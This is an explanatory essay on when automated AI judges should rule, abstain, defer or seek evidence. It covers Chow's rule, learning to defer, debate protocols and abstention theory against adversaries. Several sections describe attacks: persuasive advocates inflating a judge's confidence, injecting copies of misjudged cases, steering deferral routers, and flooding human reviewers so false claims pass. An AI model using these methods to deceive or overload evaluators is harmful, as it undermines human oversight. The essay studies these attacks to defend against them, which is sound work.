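# When an AI judge should abstain, defer or ask for more evidence

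## The choices open to an automated judge

An automated judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that evaluates claims or answers from people or other AI systems. It may pick the better of two answers to a question, or label a claim true or false based on some evidence. People use such judges mainly because human judgement is slow and costly. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on annotating American case law with language models, lists education, benchmarking AI systems, legal reasoning and content moderation among their uses.

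An AI judge can grade another model's output so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read thousands of answers. In training, the judge's score becomes the reward, and the model drifts towards whatever the judge scores highly. Fact-checking systems usually end in a judge that reads some passages and returns a verdict. A judge can also settle a dispute in which two parties give incompatible accounts and the ruling decides something such as a payment or the removal of a post. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item for researchers to state whether their model evaluates text that models wrote or annotates text from other sources. This distinction matters little to the choice of whether to rule, because in both cases the judge has to form some degree of confidence from what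 it reads and then decide how to act on it.

A judge that must choose between two contradictory claims will name a winner even when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and its verdict will look the same as one on a clear case. If the verdict is used in training, the harm spreads to the model being trained. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models, which supply scores in training, inherit a human preference for confident and fluent answers, so training teaches a model to sound sure whether or not it is right.

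There is some direct evidence that judges handle contradiction badly. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four models the same packets of evidence on 300 real-world claims. Each judge could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence". For 45 of the claims the correct label was "conflicting evidence". The best judge got seven of those right, two others got one each, and the fourth got none. In another condition, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The procedures they tested still ruled on 7% to 14% of the claims, even though "not enough information" was an available answer. Some of those rulings may have drawn on what a model had learned in training, so they were not necessarily all mistakes. A judge limited to "supported"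 and "refuted" would have had to rule on every claim.

### Four acts

An AI judge that isn't required to give a verdict has four options. It can decide, giving a verdict for one of the answers. It can abstain, leaving the case undecided. It can defer, passing the case to a stronger model or a person. Or it can request evidence by running a search, redoing a calculation or asking someone a question, and then choose again with the new information.

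Much of the older literature treats abstaining and deferring as one act, "rejection", but they have different consequences. An abstention leaves the case undecided, and somebody has to live with the result, such as a disputed payment that stays frozen or a post that stays up. If the judge defers, someone else eventually gives a verdict, which can also be wrong.

### Deciding or abstaining: Chow's rule

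The standard rule for choosing between a verdict and an abstention comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for recognising printed characters. He published it in 1957 and developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Let a correct verdict cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. Let p be the probability, given everything the judge has read, that its most probable answer is right. Any other answer would be wrong at least as often, so this is the only verdict worth considering. It is wrong with probability 1 − p, and deciding therefore has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining loses c for certain. Deciding is the better act when

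1 − p ≤ c, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c.

When ruling and abstaining have the same expected loss, the judge can do either. If the loss from an abstention is a fifth of the loss from an error, their ratio c is 0.20, and the judge should rule only when it is at least 80% sure. Only the ratio matters, so both losses can be measured in dollars or both in hours.

The judge can apply this rule without knowing the exact probability that its answer is correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, and the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. With only two possible answers, the judge abstains when the probability of either one lies between c and 1 − c. That range disappears once c reaches 0.5, because one of the two answers is always at least 50% likely.

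If c is 1, an abstention is penalized as much as an error, so the threshold falls to zero and the judge should always rule. Most tests of language models create this situation, because they mark answers only as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* concludes that the best strategy under such marking is never to abstain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the instructions and penalising errors accordingly. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and an error loses λ points. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is therefore 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with c equal to 1/(1 + λ).

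Developers have built the same penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. Each penalty fixes a single threshold, so a judge trained to a 50% threshold is a poor fit for disputes in which a wrong ruling is ten times worse than none.

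All of this assumes that p is right. A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer and reported better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds suit a classifier that consistently misjudges some classes, but it is less clear how they could help with errors that someone causes on purpose.

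### Coverage and selective risk

Often nobody can say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an automated driving system that hands control back to the driver. They instead use two quantities that can be counted. Coverage is the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A judge that rules on 60 of 100 disputes and gets 3 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%. Neither figure means much alone, since a judge that ruled on only one of the 100 disputes, correctly, would have a selective risk of zero.

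Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To draw it, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that reason from scientific evidence, moves the confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and computes both quantities at each step. The area under the curve then serves as a summary, and smaller is better. An image classifier that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, shows the usual shape. It erred on about 6.5% of images when it answered every time. At 96% coverage the error rate was 4.9%, at 90% coverage 2.6%, and at 79% coverage 0.9%. (They set each threshold on labelled images, by a method that keeps the error rate under a chosen ceiling with high probability.)

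Someone who runs a judge can thus set a penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three problems have the same kind of solution. The judge works out the expected error on each case, rules on the case if that error is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. On cases exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random. Only the position of the threshold differs between the three problems, and it is easy to misplace. With a maximum selective risk of 5%, the judge can still rule on some cases where its chance of error exceeds 5%. If half the cases carry a 2% risk and the other half 8%, it can rule on all of them and average 5%.

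Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate alone. When c rises slightly, the cases that newly receive a verdict have a chance of error of almost exactly c. Adding up the expected errors from each such group, starting at c = 0, gives the total error rate without an answer key. The total is correct only if the judge's probabilities are. An overconfident judge would calculate too low an error rate for itself, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem.

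Verdicts from the fact-checking judges of Pavlíček and colleagues show the trade-off. The smaller of two models from the same family ruled on 203 of the 300 claims (counting "conflicting evidence" as a ruling) and was right on 75% of those. The larger ruled on 146 and was right on 81%. The study scores judges by correct labels out of 300, which puts the smaller judge ahead by 186 to 156. Chow's loss can reverse the order. If every claim without a ruling counts as an abstention with a loss of 0.20, the smaller judge loses about 0.23 per claim and the larger just under 0.20. Abstaining on everything would lose exactly 0.20, so the smaller judge is worse than no judge and the larger is barely better. The smaller judge comes out ahead only if the loss for an abstention is more than about 0.39 of the loss for an error. The researchers deliberately included many hard claims, so the figures would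 differ on an ordinary mix, but the comparison would still depend on c, the loss for an abstention.

### Deferring: the threshold depends on who receives the case

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. But when a judge defers, the loss depends on the errors of the person or model that rules instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this problem "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would have the model pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, though, the model should give its own answer despite its uncertainty.

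Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the objective down for a classifier and an expert. On each case the system pays for the classifier's error if the classifier rules, and for the expert's error if the case goes to the expert. The aim is to minimise the average of what the system pays. The best policy defers when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right on that case. Consulting an expert usually costs something too, and a fee fits in easily. Let e be the probability that the next decision maker errs on this particular case, and f the fee, in units where an error costs 1. Deferring then has an expected loss of e + f, and the judge should keep the case when

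p ≥ 1 − e − f.

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a slightly more general cost that also weights the expert's error.

If a reviewer errs 10% of the time and each deferral carries a penalty of 0.05, the judge should decide only the cases on which it is at least 85% sure. If the reviewer errs 30% of the time and the penalty is the same, the threshold drops to 65%. A judge that is 70% sure should therefore defer to the better reviewer, but decide the case itself if only the worse one is available. Madras and colleagues proved that this rule reduces to abstention with a fixed penalty when the next decision maker has the same expected loss on every case.

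The reviewer's error rate on the case at hand, e, is hard to estimate. Their average over all cases can be a poor substitute, because the cases that reach a reviewer are the ones the judge found difficult. A reviewer who is right nine times in ten overall may be guessing on those cases, or may do better than expected because they have records the judge lacks. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the designer has a sample of the expert's past decisions to learn from. They also show that training a classifier first and comparing its confidence with the expert's afterwards can be a mistake, because a simple model should use its limited capacity on the cases the expert gets wrong. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

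### What further evidence is worth

Asking for more evidence doesn't decide the case, so its value depends on what the judge does next. The rule for calculating that value comes from decision theory of the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which credits Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), applies the rule to language models that must choose between acting on a vague request and asking the user what they meant.

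1. Find the best act on present beliefs and its expected value.
2. For each reply the question might bring, update the beliefs and find the best act and its expected value again.
3. Average those values, weighting each by the probability of the reply.
4. Subtract the value from step 1, then subtract the cost of asking.

If the result is positive for some question, ask the question with the highest result, and repeat. Otherwise stop and act.

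So a fact that could not change the decision is worth nothing, however relevant it sounds. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to test AI agents that help a person plan. For each fact that only the person knows, a solver computes the regret that can result if the agent doesn't know it. Facts that leave the plan unchanged serve as controls.

A simpler policy is to keep asking until confidence passes a fixed level. Dong and colleagues object that such a level ignores the stakes. In one experiment, the model played an animal guessing game, where a correct guess earned 1 point, and also diagnosed diseases, where a correct diagnosis earned 10. When each question deducted 0.01 points, the value-of-information rule earned 14.14 points and the best fixed confidence level earned 11.49. Across all their tasks and deductions, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in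 18 of 20 conditions. But it looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies a smaller version of the problem, in which a model may run one search before it answers. Searching is penalised by a discount factor, so the model should search if its chance of being right afterwards, multiplied by that factor, is at least its chance of being right now. With a factor of 0.9, a model with a 70% chance of being right should search only if the search is expected to raise that chance to at least about 78%.

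How much a judge gains by asking for more evidence depends on who supplies it. Dong and colleagues have the model predict how the user would reply if each hypothesis were true. This makes sense for a user who wants a flight to London, but someone who wants to win a dispute may give the same reply whichever hypothesis is true. Under the rule, such a reply should leave the model's beliefs unchanged, so the judge would gain nothing by asking for it.

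### Advocates, debate and consultancy

An advocate is a model or person that argues to the judge for one answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Most research on advocates uses one of two protocols.

Debate is a protocol in which two advocates argue against each other before a judge. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), both advocates state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and each advocate's only goal is to win.

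Consultancy is a protocol in which a single advocate argues to the judge for an answer that may be true or false, with no opponent to point out flaws.

The hope behind debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, though theorists can prove a good deal about what honest play achieves under idealised assumptions. In their basic game, the judge cannot decline to choose a winner, and the debate does not end when the judge feels certain. In their example, two advocates argue over where someone should go on holiday. Bali looks clearly better than Alaska until one advocate mentions that the passport will not arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge that stopped as soon as it felt sure would have stopped too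 early at least once.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical dispute with two possible answers, a calibrated judge has read the evidence and considers one answer 70% likely. An error carries a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.20. A reviewer errs on 10% of such cases and charges a fee of 0.05, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.15. The judge can also run a test that gives the right result 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and adds 0.03 to the loss.

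| Policy | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Decide now | 0.30 |
| Abstain | 0.20 |
| Defer | 0.15 |
| Test, then decide if the result is favourable and defer if it is contrary | 0.11 |

The last figure is the sum of three parts. The test favours the judge's answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. After a favourable result, the answer has a 0.63/0.66, or about 95%, chance of being right, so the judge should decide. Errors in these cases add 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the total. A contrary result has probability 0.34 and lowers the chance that the answer is right to about 21%. Switching to the other answer would then have an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.20 for abstaining and 0.15 for deferring. The judge therefore defers, which adds 0.34 × 0.15 = 0.051. The test itself adds 0.03, so the total is 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.051 = 0.111.

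Before the test, the judge's best option was to defer, with an expected loss of 0.15. The test is therefore worth running if it adds less than about 0.07 to the expected loss. This figure depends on the reviewer still erring on only 10% of cases where the test has contradicted the judge. If those cases are harder and the reviewer errs on more than 15% of them, the judge should abstain after a contrary result, and the total expected loss rises to about 0.13.

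With these losses, the judge should test first whenever its confidence is below about 94%, and decide at once above that. A judge that is 70% sure of an answer then hears an advocate argue for it fluently, without new evidence, and becomes 97% sure. Deciding now appears to have an expected loss of 0.03, compared with about 0.05 for testing first and 0.15 for deferring, so the judge decides. But because the speech added no evidence, three in ten of the answers it rated at 70% are still wrong. The real expected loss is 0.30, almost three times what it would have been if the judge had never heard the advocate and had tested first.

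To justify moving from 70% to 97% confidence, a judge needs evidence about 14 times as likely to appear if the answer is true as if it is false. A favourable result on the test, which is right 90% of the time, is only 9 times as likely, so the judge has in effect given an empty speech more weight than that result would deserve.

Persuasion can itself be evidence, since true claims are sometimes easier to argue for, and debate assumes that rebuttal makes them so. But being persuaded justifies 97% confidence only if the advocate is much more likely to persuade the judge of true claims than of false ones. If the advocate could persuade the judge of every true claim and only half of the false ones, being persuaded would justify about 82% confidence, at which the judge should still run the test.

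Every rule described here depends on a probability that an advocate can influence. Raising that probability makes the judge less likely to abstain, defer or order another test. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) also showed, in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, that small changes to an input can send a case to a decision maker of the attacker's choosing. If advocates raised the judge's confidence by the same amount on every claim, true claims would still tend to rank above false ones, so a higher threshold, set on cases with known answers, would undo most of the effect. Confident deception, in which an advocate makes the judge sure of a false claim, is harder to correct because it can rank the false claim above the true ones. Any threshold that accepts the true claims then accepts the false one too.

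## Theory: abstaining when an adversary chooses the cases

A confidence threshold controls a judge's errors only on cases like the ones used to set it. Suppose a judge rules on 1,000 honest cases and gets 50 of them wrong, a selective risk of 5%. Someone who benefits from wrong verdicts finds one of the 50 and submits it another 500 times. The judge is as confident about each copy as about the original, so it rules on all of them and gets them all wrong. It has now made 550 errors in 1,500 verdicts, a selective risk of about 37%.

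Raising the threshold above the copied case's confidence makes the judge abstain on these copies, but also on many honest cases. If the judge still rules wrongly on any case above the new threshold, the adversary can copy that case instead, and enough copies can push the judge's selective risk as close to 100% as the adversary likes. Training the judge to withstand small changes to its input doesn't help either, because the adversary copies the case without changing it.

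In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this argument to show that a judge can't protect itself by examining each case in isolation. Theorists have since found two ways around this problem. The judge can look at a large batch of new cases together before choosing which to rule on, or it can learn the right answer after each verdict and correct itself.

### Judging a batch: PQ learning

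In the batch version, the judge has n labelled cases drawn from a distribution P, the honest cases. It also has n new cases without labels, drawn from another distribution Q, which may be anything at all. One fixed rule f gives the true label of every case in both. The judge produces a classifier h and a set S of cases on which it is willing to rule. Goldwasser and colleagues measure two things:

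rejection rate on P = probability that a case from P falls outside S

error rate on Q = probability that a case from Q falls inside S and h labels it wrongly

A learner "PQ-learns" a class of rules if, for every P, every Q and every true rule f in the class, the sum of these two rates is at most ε with high probability, given a reasonable amount of data.

The error rate on Q counts errors as a share of all cases from Q, including those on which the judge abstains, so it differs from the selective risk. A judge that rules on 2% of an adversary's cases and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 1% but a selective risk of 50%.

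It may seem odd to limit abstentions on P when the judge will be working on Q. But Q could consist entirely of cases about which the labelled data reveal nothing, and then the judge ought to abstain on all of them. The most that anyone can promise is relative:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + distance between P and Q

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality holds because drawing a case from P and altering it with a probability equal to the distance can produce a case from Q. Every abstention is then either on an altered case or on one where the judge would have abstained under P anyway. If 500 of 1,500 cases are an adversary's copies and the rest are honest, the distance is at most a third, so a judge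 that abstains on 2% of honest cases will abstain on no more than about 35% of all cases. If P and Q don't overlap, the inequality allows the judge to abstain on every case.

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals on a line to illustrate how a batch helps. The true rule labels a number positive if it lies in some unknown interval. If the labelled cases include positives, the judge can answer "positive" between the outermost positives, answer "negative" from the nearest negatives outwards, and abstain in the two gaps. It then never errs, whatever Q is. If all the labelled cases are negative, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring cases. The judge can abstain in every gap that contains more than k of the new cases and answer "negative" everywhere else. It then makes at most k errors, because the interval fits inside a single gap. A judge that saw the new cases one by one would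 have no reason to treat a crowded gap differently from the others, because only the number of new cases in it sets it apart.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of rules:

1. Find a rule h in the class that fits the labelled cases.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every labelled case but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the new cases still accepted.
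3. If the disagreements make up more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever the two rules differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on the cases that remain.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Errors are limited because the true rule f is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with h on all the labelled cases, so the search would have continued if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted batch. With the 500 copies, f and h disagree on at least a third of the batch, so any ε below a third forces the judge to abstain on the copies. The algorithm accepts most honest cases because it never rejects a labelled case, and honest new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

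The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, written d, which is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a cut-off on a line and 2 for an interval. Rejectron keeps both rates to the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, whereas ordinary learning with P equal to Q achieves d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, a version of the theorem for altered batches guarantees at most about 6% errors on the batch and 6% abstentions on the original, unaltered cases. This guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the labelled data, h and the algorithm, and alters as many of the new cases as it likes. Halving those figures takes roughly four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better in general than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled cases from Q. The batch must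 also be large, because when the number of new cases, m, is smaller than n, the best possible rate against an adversary is of order √(d/m).

They tested a simpler relative of the algorithm on handwritten letters, using 56,000 labelled images of eight lower-case letters. For each letter, the adversary found one image that a trained classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing the brightness of a single pixel by at most 4 steps out of 256. The test set of 48,000 images combined these copies with an equal number of honest images. SelectiveNet, a neural network by Geifman and El-Yaniv that learns when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on honest letters and 77% on the attacked set. (Half of the attacked set was honest, so the 77% probably describes the copies alone.) The researchers' simpler method trained one model to tell new images from labelled ones and abstained on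 images that were clearly new. At a suitable threshold, it rejected few honest images and made few errors on the rest. But thousands of near-identical images are easy to spot as a group, and this method runs for only one round, unlike the algorithm in the theorem.

SelectiveNet performed well when the unfamiliar images were upper-case letters instead of images chosen by an adversary. It abstained on 46% of the images, nearly all of them upper-case, and its error rate was 0.8%. Ordinary selective classification can therefore handle some unfamiliar cases, but it fails when an adversary searches for familiar-looking cases that it gets wrong.

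Step 2 of Rejectron is also hard to carry out because it requires finding the best-fitting rule in a class, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that accepting or refusing the whole batch is no easier, because any efficient method for refusing whole batches can be turned into an efficient method for refusing single cases. If the honest cases can have any distribution, an efficient method of either kind for halfspaces (rules that split the cases with a flat boundary) would solve a learning problem that has been open for decades.

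Restricting the honest cases can make the problem tractable. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient PQ learners for halfspaces if the honest cases follow a Gaussian distribution, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) combines polynomial regression with a filter that decides which new cases to accept. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently with no assumption about either distribution if it may ask for the labels of cases it chooses before the new batch arrives. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach beyond classification to systems that learn by imitating a demonstrator.

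### Cases that arrive one at a time

A judge often can't wait for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a judge that sees T cases in sequence. Before each round, the adversary decides whether to let an honest case through or inject one of its own. The judge rules or abstains, then learns the true label, but never finds out which cases were injected. Its total error is

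(wrong verdicts on any case) + (abstentions on honest cases)

Abstaining on an injected case does not add to the total. If it did, the adversary could make the total grow in proportion to the number of cases it injects, even for very simple rules.

In a simple example, each case is a number, and numbers above an unknown cut-off are positive. The judge abstains only between the highest negative and the lowest positive it has seen so far, so it never gives a wrong verdict. Among the first n honest cases, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off would fall in that gap if it came last, so the nth honest case falls there with a probability of at most about 2/n. Over a million cases, that adds up to fewer than 30 expected abstentions on honest cases. Injected cases can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this total. A judge that had to rule every time would make many mistakes, because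 the adversary could keep choosing numbers inside the gap.

For richer classes of rules, abstaining whenever there is any doubt is too cautious. Goel and colleagues instead let the judge risk a verdict when a mistake would teach it a lot. The judge keeps track of the rules that fit everything it has seen, and measures their variety as the probability that they could label k fresh honest cases in every possible way. For each new case, it calculates how much of this variety would remain under each of the two labels. If both labels would leave at least 60% of it, the judge abstains. Otherwise it picks the label that would leave more. If that label is wrong, the variety falls below 60% of what it was, which can't happen very often. The judge seldom abstains on an honest case, because such a case seldom leaves a lot of variety under both labels.

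If the judge knows the distribution of honest cases, this method makes at most about d² log T wrong verdicts and 6d abstentions on honest cases, on average. With d = 10 and a million cases, that is roughly 1,400 wrong verdicts and 60 abstentions, however many of the million the adversary injects. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines the measurements for all values of k into one weighted sum, which cuts the bound on wrong verdicts to the order of d log T. In the same example, the paper's judge makes at most about 480 wrong verdicts and abstains on two honest cases on average.

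Knowing the honest distribution is a demanding requirement. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that estimating the necessary quantities directly could take a number of samples that grows like T raised to a multiple of d. They also prove that this knowledge matters, because even with d = 1, a judge without it can't keep its total error below the order of √T.

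In their construction, the cases come in about √T blocks of √T cases each, and one block, chosen at random, is honest. The adversary generates the others in the same way, so the judge can't tell which block is honest. Within each block, about one possible case in √T is positive, and the judge can't tell which until it appears. Ruling on a case before then has about a 1/√T chance of being wrong. Abstaining has about the same expected penalty, because it is penalized only if the case is honest, which has a probability of about 1/√T. Over T cases, the expected total is about √T for either choice.

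An adversary can use copies to ruin the estimate of a judge that doesn't know the honest distribution and tries to estimate it from past cases. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the judge removes each past case in turn and checks whether the others would have settled its label. The share of unsettled cases measures how uncertain the judge still is. If the adversary adds many copies of one old case, each copy settles the label of the others, and the share falls towards zero although the judge has learned nothing. Their algorithm therefore adds up the unsettled sets of cases without dividing by the size of the history.

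*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension when the honest distribution is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues then improved it to the best possible rate. The table leaves out constants and, in Yu and Blanchard's row, logarithms. Whoever runs the judge can choose α, which is between 0 and 1 (at most 1/3 for Yu and Blanchard).

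| Result | Honest distribution | Wrong verdicts | Abstentions on honest cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goel and colleagues | Known | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | d log T | At most 2 |
| Goel and colleagues, d = 1 only | Unknown | √(T log T) | √(T log T) |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | T^(3α) | d² T^(1−α) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | T^α | d T^(1−α) |

The last row shows a tradeoff between wrong verdicts and abstentions on honest cases. Their product is dT, so ten times fewer wrong verdicts mean ten times more abstentions. With d = 10 and T = one million cases, a judge can have about 3,200 of each. To have only 100 wrong verdicts, it must abstain on roughly 100,000 honest cases. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor.

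The last two rows assume that the adversary fixes its injected cases in advance. An adversary that reacts to the judge's past verdicts is harder to handle. For linear rules and some other structured classes, Blanchard and colleagues get close to the same exchange rate, with larger factors that depend on the class. Yu and Blanchard list the problem for general classes as an open question.

It is also generous to assume that the judge sees the true label after every case, because often nobody investigates after an abstention. Blanchard and colleagues reach almost the same guarantee against an adversary that fixes its cases in advance, even when the judge sees the true label only after giving a verdict.

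### Attacks on deferral

If the judge can also defer, an adversary can try to influence who decides. Montreuil and colleagues study a system in which a router sends each case either to a main model or to one of several experts, all trained beforehand. They test an attack that steers a case to a chosen expert, who might be weak or might be the adversary's partner and paid per case. They also test an attack that tries to send the case to anyone but the best decision maker.

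Their defence, called SARD, adds a penalty to the router's usual training loss, which penalises sending a case to the wrong decision maker. The added penalty depends on how much a small change to the input can shift the router's scores, so the router learns to treat similar cases similarly. Under some technical conditions, a router that gets close to the minimum of this combined loss is guaranteed to get close to the lowest worst-case routing loss that its class of routers can achieve. That lowest loss may still be high, and the guarantee does not limit how many cases go to the wrong decision maker.

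On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories, an undefended router got 72.8% of the images right without an attack, 17.2% under an attack that tries to misroute cases in any way, and 13.4% under an attack that steers them to a weak expert. With the SARD defence, accuracy was 67.0% without an attack, 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second. SARD therefore lowered accuracy by almost six points when there was no attack, but recovered much of the accuracy lost under attack. On a house-price task, both routers had a typical error of 0.17 without an attack. Under the attack that steers cases to a weak expert, the error rose to 0.41 for the undefended router and 0.18 for SARD.

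These attacks make numerically small changes to an image or a row of data. The guarantee doesn't cover an advocate adding three paragraphs to a case file, because that change isn't small in the same sense.

### Flooding the reviewer

An adversary may not care who decides its cases if they leave the reviewer no time for others. Montreuil and colleagues mention overloading as a threat, but their loss function penalizes each deferral separately and does not limit how many cases an expert can take. The sequential theory accounts for even less of this burden, because it has no penalty for abstaining on injected cases. Yet Yu and Blanchard suggest that an abstention could prompt human review in medicine or driving, which would take a person's time whether or not the case was injected.

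Suppose a judge receives 1,000 honest disputes a day and defers 80 of them to a reviewer who can handle 100. An adversary starts submitting 400 more a day, written to be hard to decide, and the judge defers them all. The reviewer now receives 480 cases a day. If the reviewer takes them in random order, they will reach about 17 of the 80 honest ones on the first day, and the backlog will grow by 380 cases a day. The judge has made no additional errors, and by the measure that Goel and colleagues use, it has performed perfectly on the injected cases.

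If every abstention or deferral carries a fixed penalty c, as in Chow's rule, no algorithm can avoid losses from the injected cases. In the cut-off example, suppose the adversary always injects the midpoint of the gap, and the true cut-off is equally likely to lie on either side. A verdict is then wrong half the time, so each injected case adds at least c or 0.5 to the expected loss, whichever is smaller. With c = 0.20, the 400 disputes add at least as much expected loss as 80 wrong verdicts.

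The operator could respond by making the judge defer less often. When there is a queue, each deferral also delays someone else's case, which might raise the penalty for deferring from 0.05 to 0.25. If the reviewer errs on 10% of cases, the confidence below which the judge defers then drops from 85% to 65%. Before the flood, a false claim that the judge found 70% convincing would have gone to the reviewer, but now the judge accepts it without review. A rule that was optimal for each case on its own therefore lets the adversary use flooding to get false claims accepted.

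It seems better to reduce the flood of cases before it reaches the reviewer. The operator could limit how many cases each party may have under review, or charge a deposit that is returned if the reviewer finds the case reasonable. Grouping similar cases, as the batch methods do, would let one human ruling settle hundreds of copies. But grouping would fail against an adversary who writes 400 substantively different disputes, which language models have made very easy to do.

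### How far the theorems reach a language-model judge

The theorems assume that a fixed rule gives the true label of each case from what the judge can see. This holds for disputes about whether a calculation is correct or whether a quotation appears in a document, because the answer depends only on the material in front of the judge. It may not hold for a dispute about whether a parcel arrived. An honest buyer and a lying buyer can have identical case files, and then no rule labels both correctly.

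Goldwasser and colleagues allow the best rule in the class to be wrong on up to a share η of the cases from both P and Q. No learner can then guarantee that the errors on Q and the abstentions on P both stay below √(η/8). For η = 2% that bound is 5%, which might be tolerable. But the adversary chooses Q, so it can submit the lying buyer's file again and again and make even the best rule wrong on most of Q.

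The complexity of the class is a more serious obstacle. A language model with billions of parameters can represent so many rules that d would far exceed any realistic number of labelled disputes, so √(d/n) would be above 1 and the bounds would guarantee nothing. A designer could leave the language model unchanged and learn only a simple rule on top, such as a weighted sum of 20 scores that the model gives each case. That class has a VC dimension of 21, small enough for the bounds to give a useful guarantee. But the theorems would then require some weighted sum of those scores to be right on every case, including the adversary's. Confident deception breaks this assumption, because a well-argued false claim can earn the same 20 scores as a true one.

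Goldwasser and colleagues' method needs a batch of cases, which only some settings can supply. A moderation system can collect a day's posts and look for suspicious clusters in the evening, and they suggest this kind of retrospective use when decisions can't wait. A judge of a single large dispute has no batch. The sequential methods don't need one, but they require the correct answer after every verdict. Blanchard and colleagues motivate their version with a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and receives the answer moments later. A judge of disputes may never receive it. Without corrections, the judge can make the same mistake on all 500 copies of a case, whereas with a fixed truth and prompt feedback it would make the mistake once.

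The theorems guarantee few abstentions only on honest cases, not on ones an adversary has injected or altered. This distinction is hard to apply to a dispute, where the adversary may be one of the two sides contributing to the same file. If an honest seller asks for payment and the buyer adds pages of confusing material, the file counts as altered, and the theory doesn't treat abstaining on it as an error. But an abstention may be all the buyer wanted if it keeps the money frozen.

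A judge that abstains on cases unlike its labelled data will also abstain more often on honest people whom the data underrepresent. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such situations and recommend collecting more varied data instead, even if that costs more.

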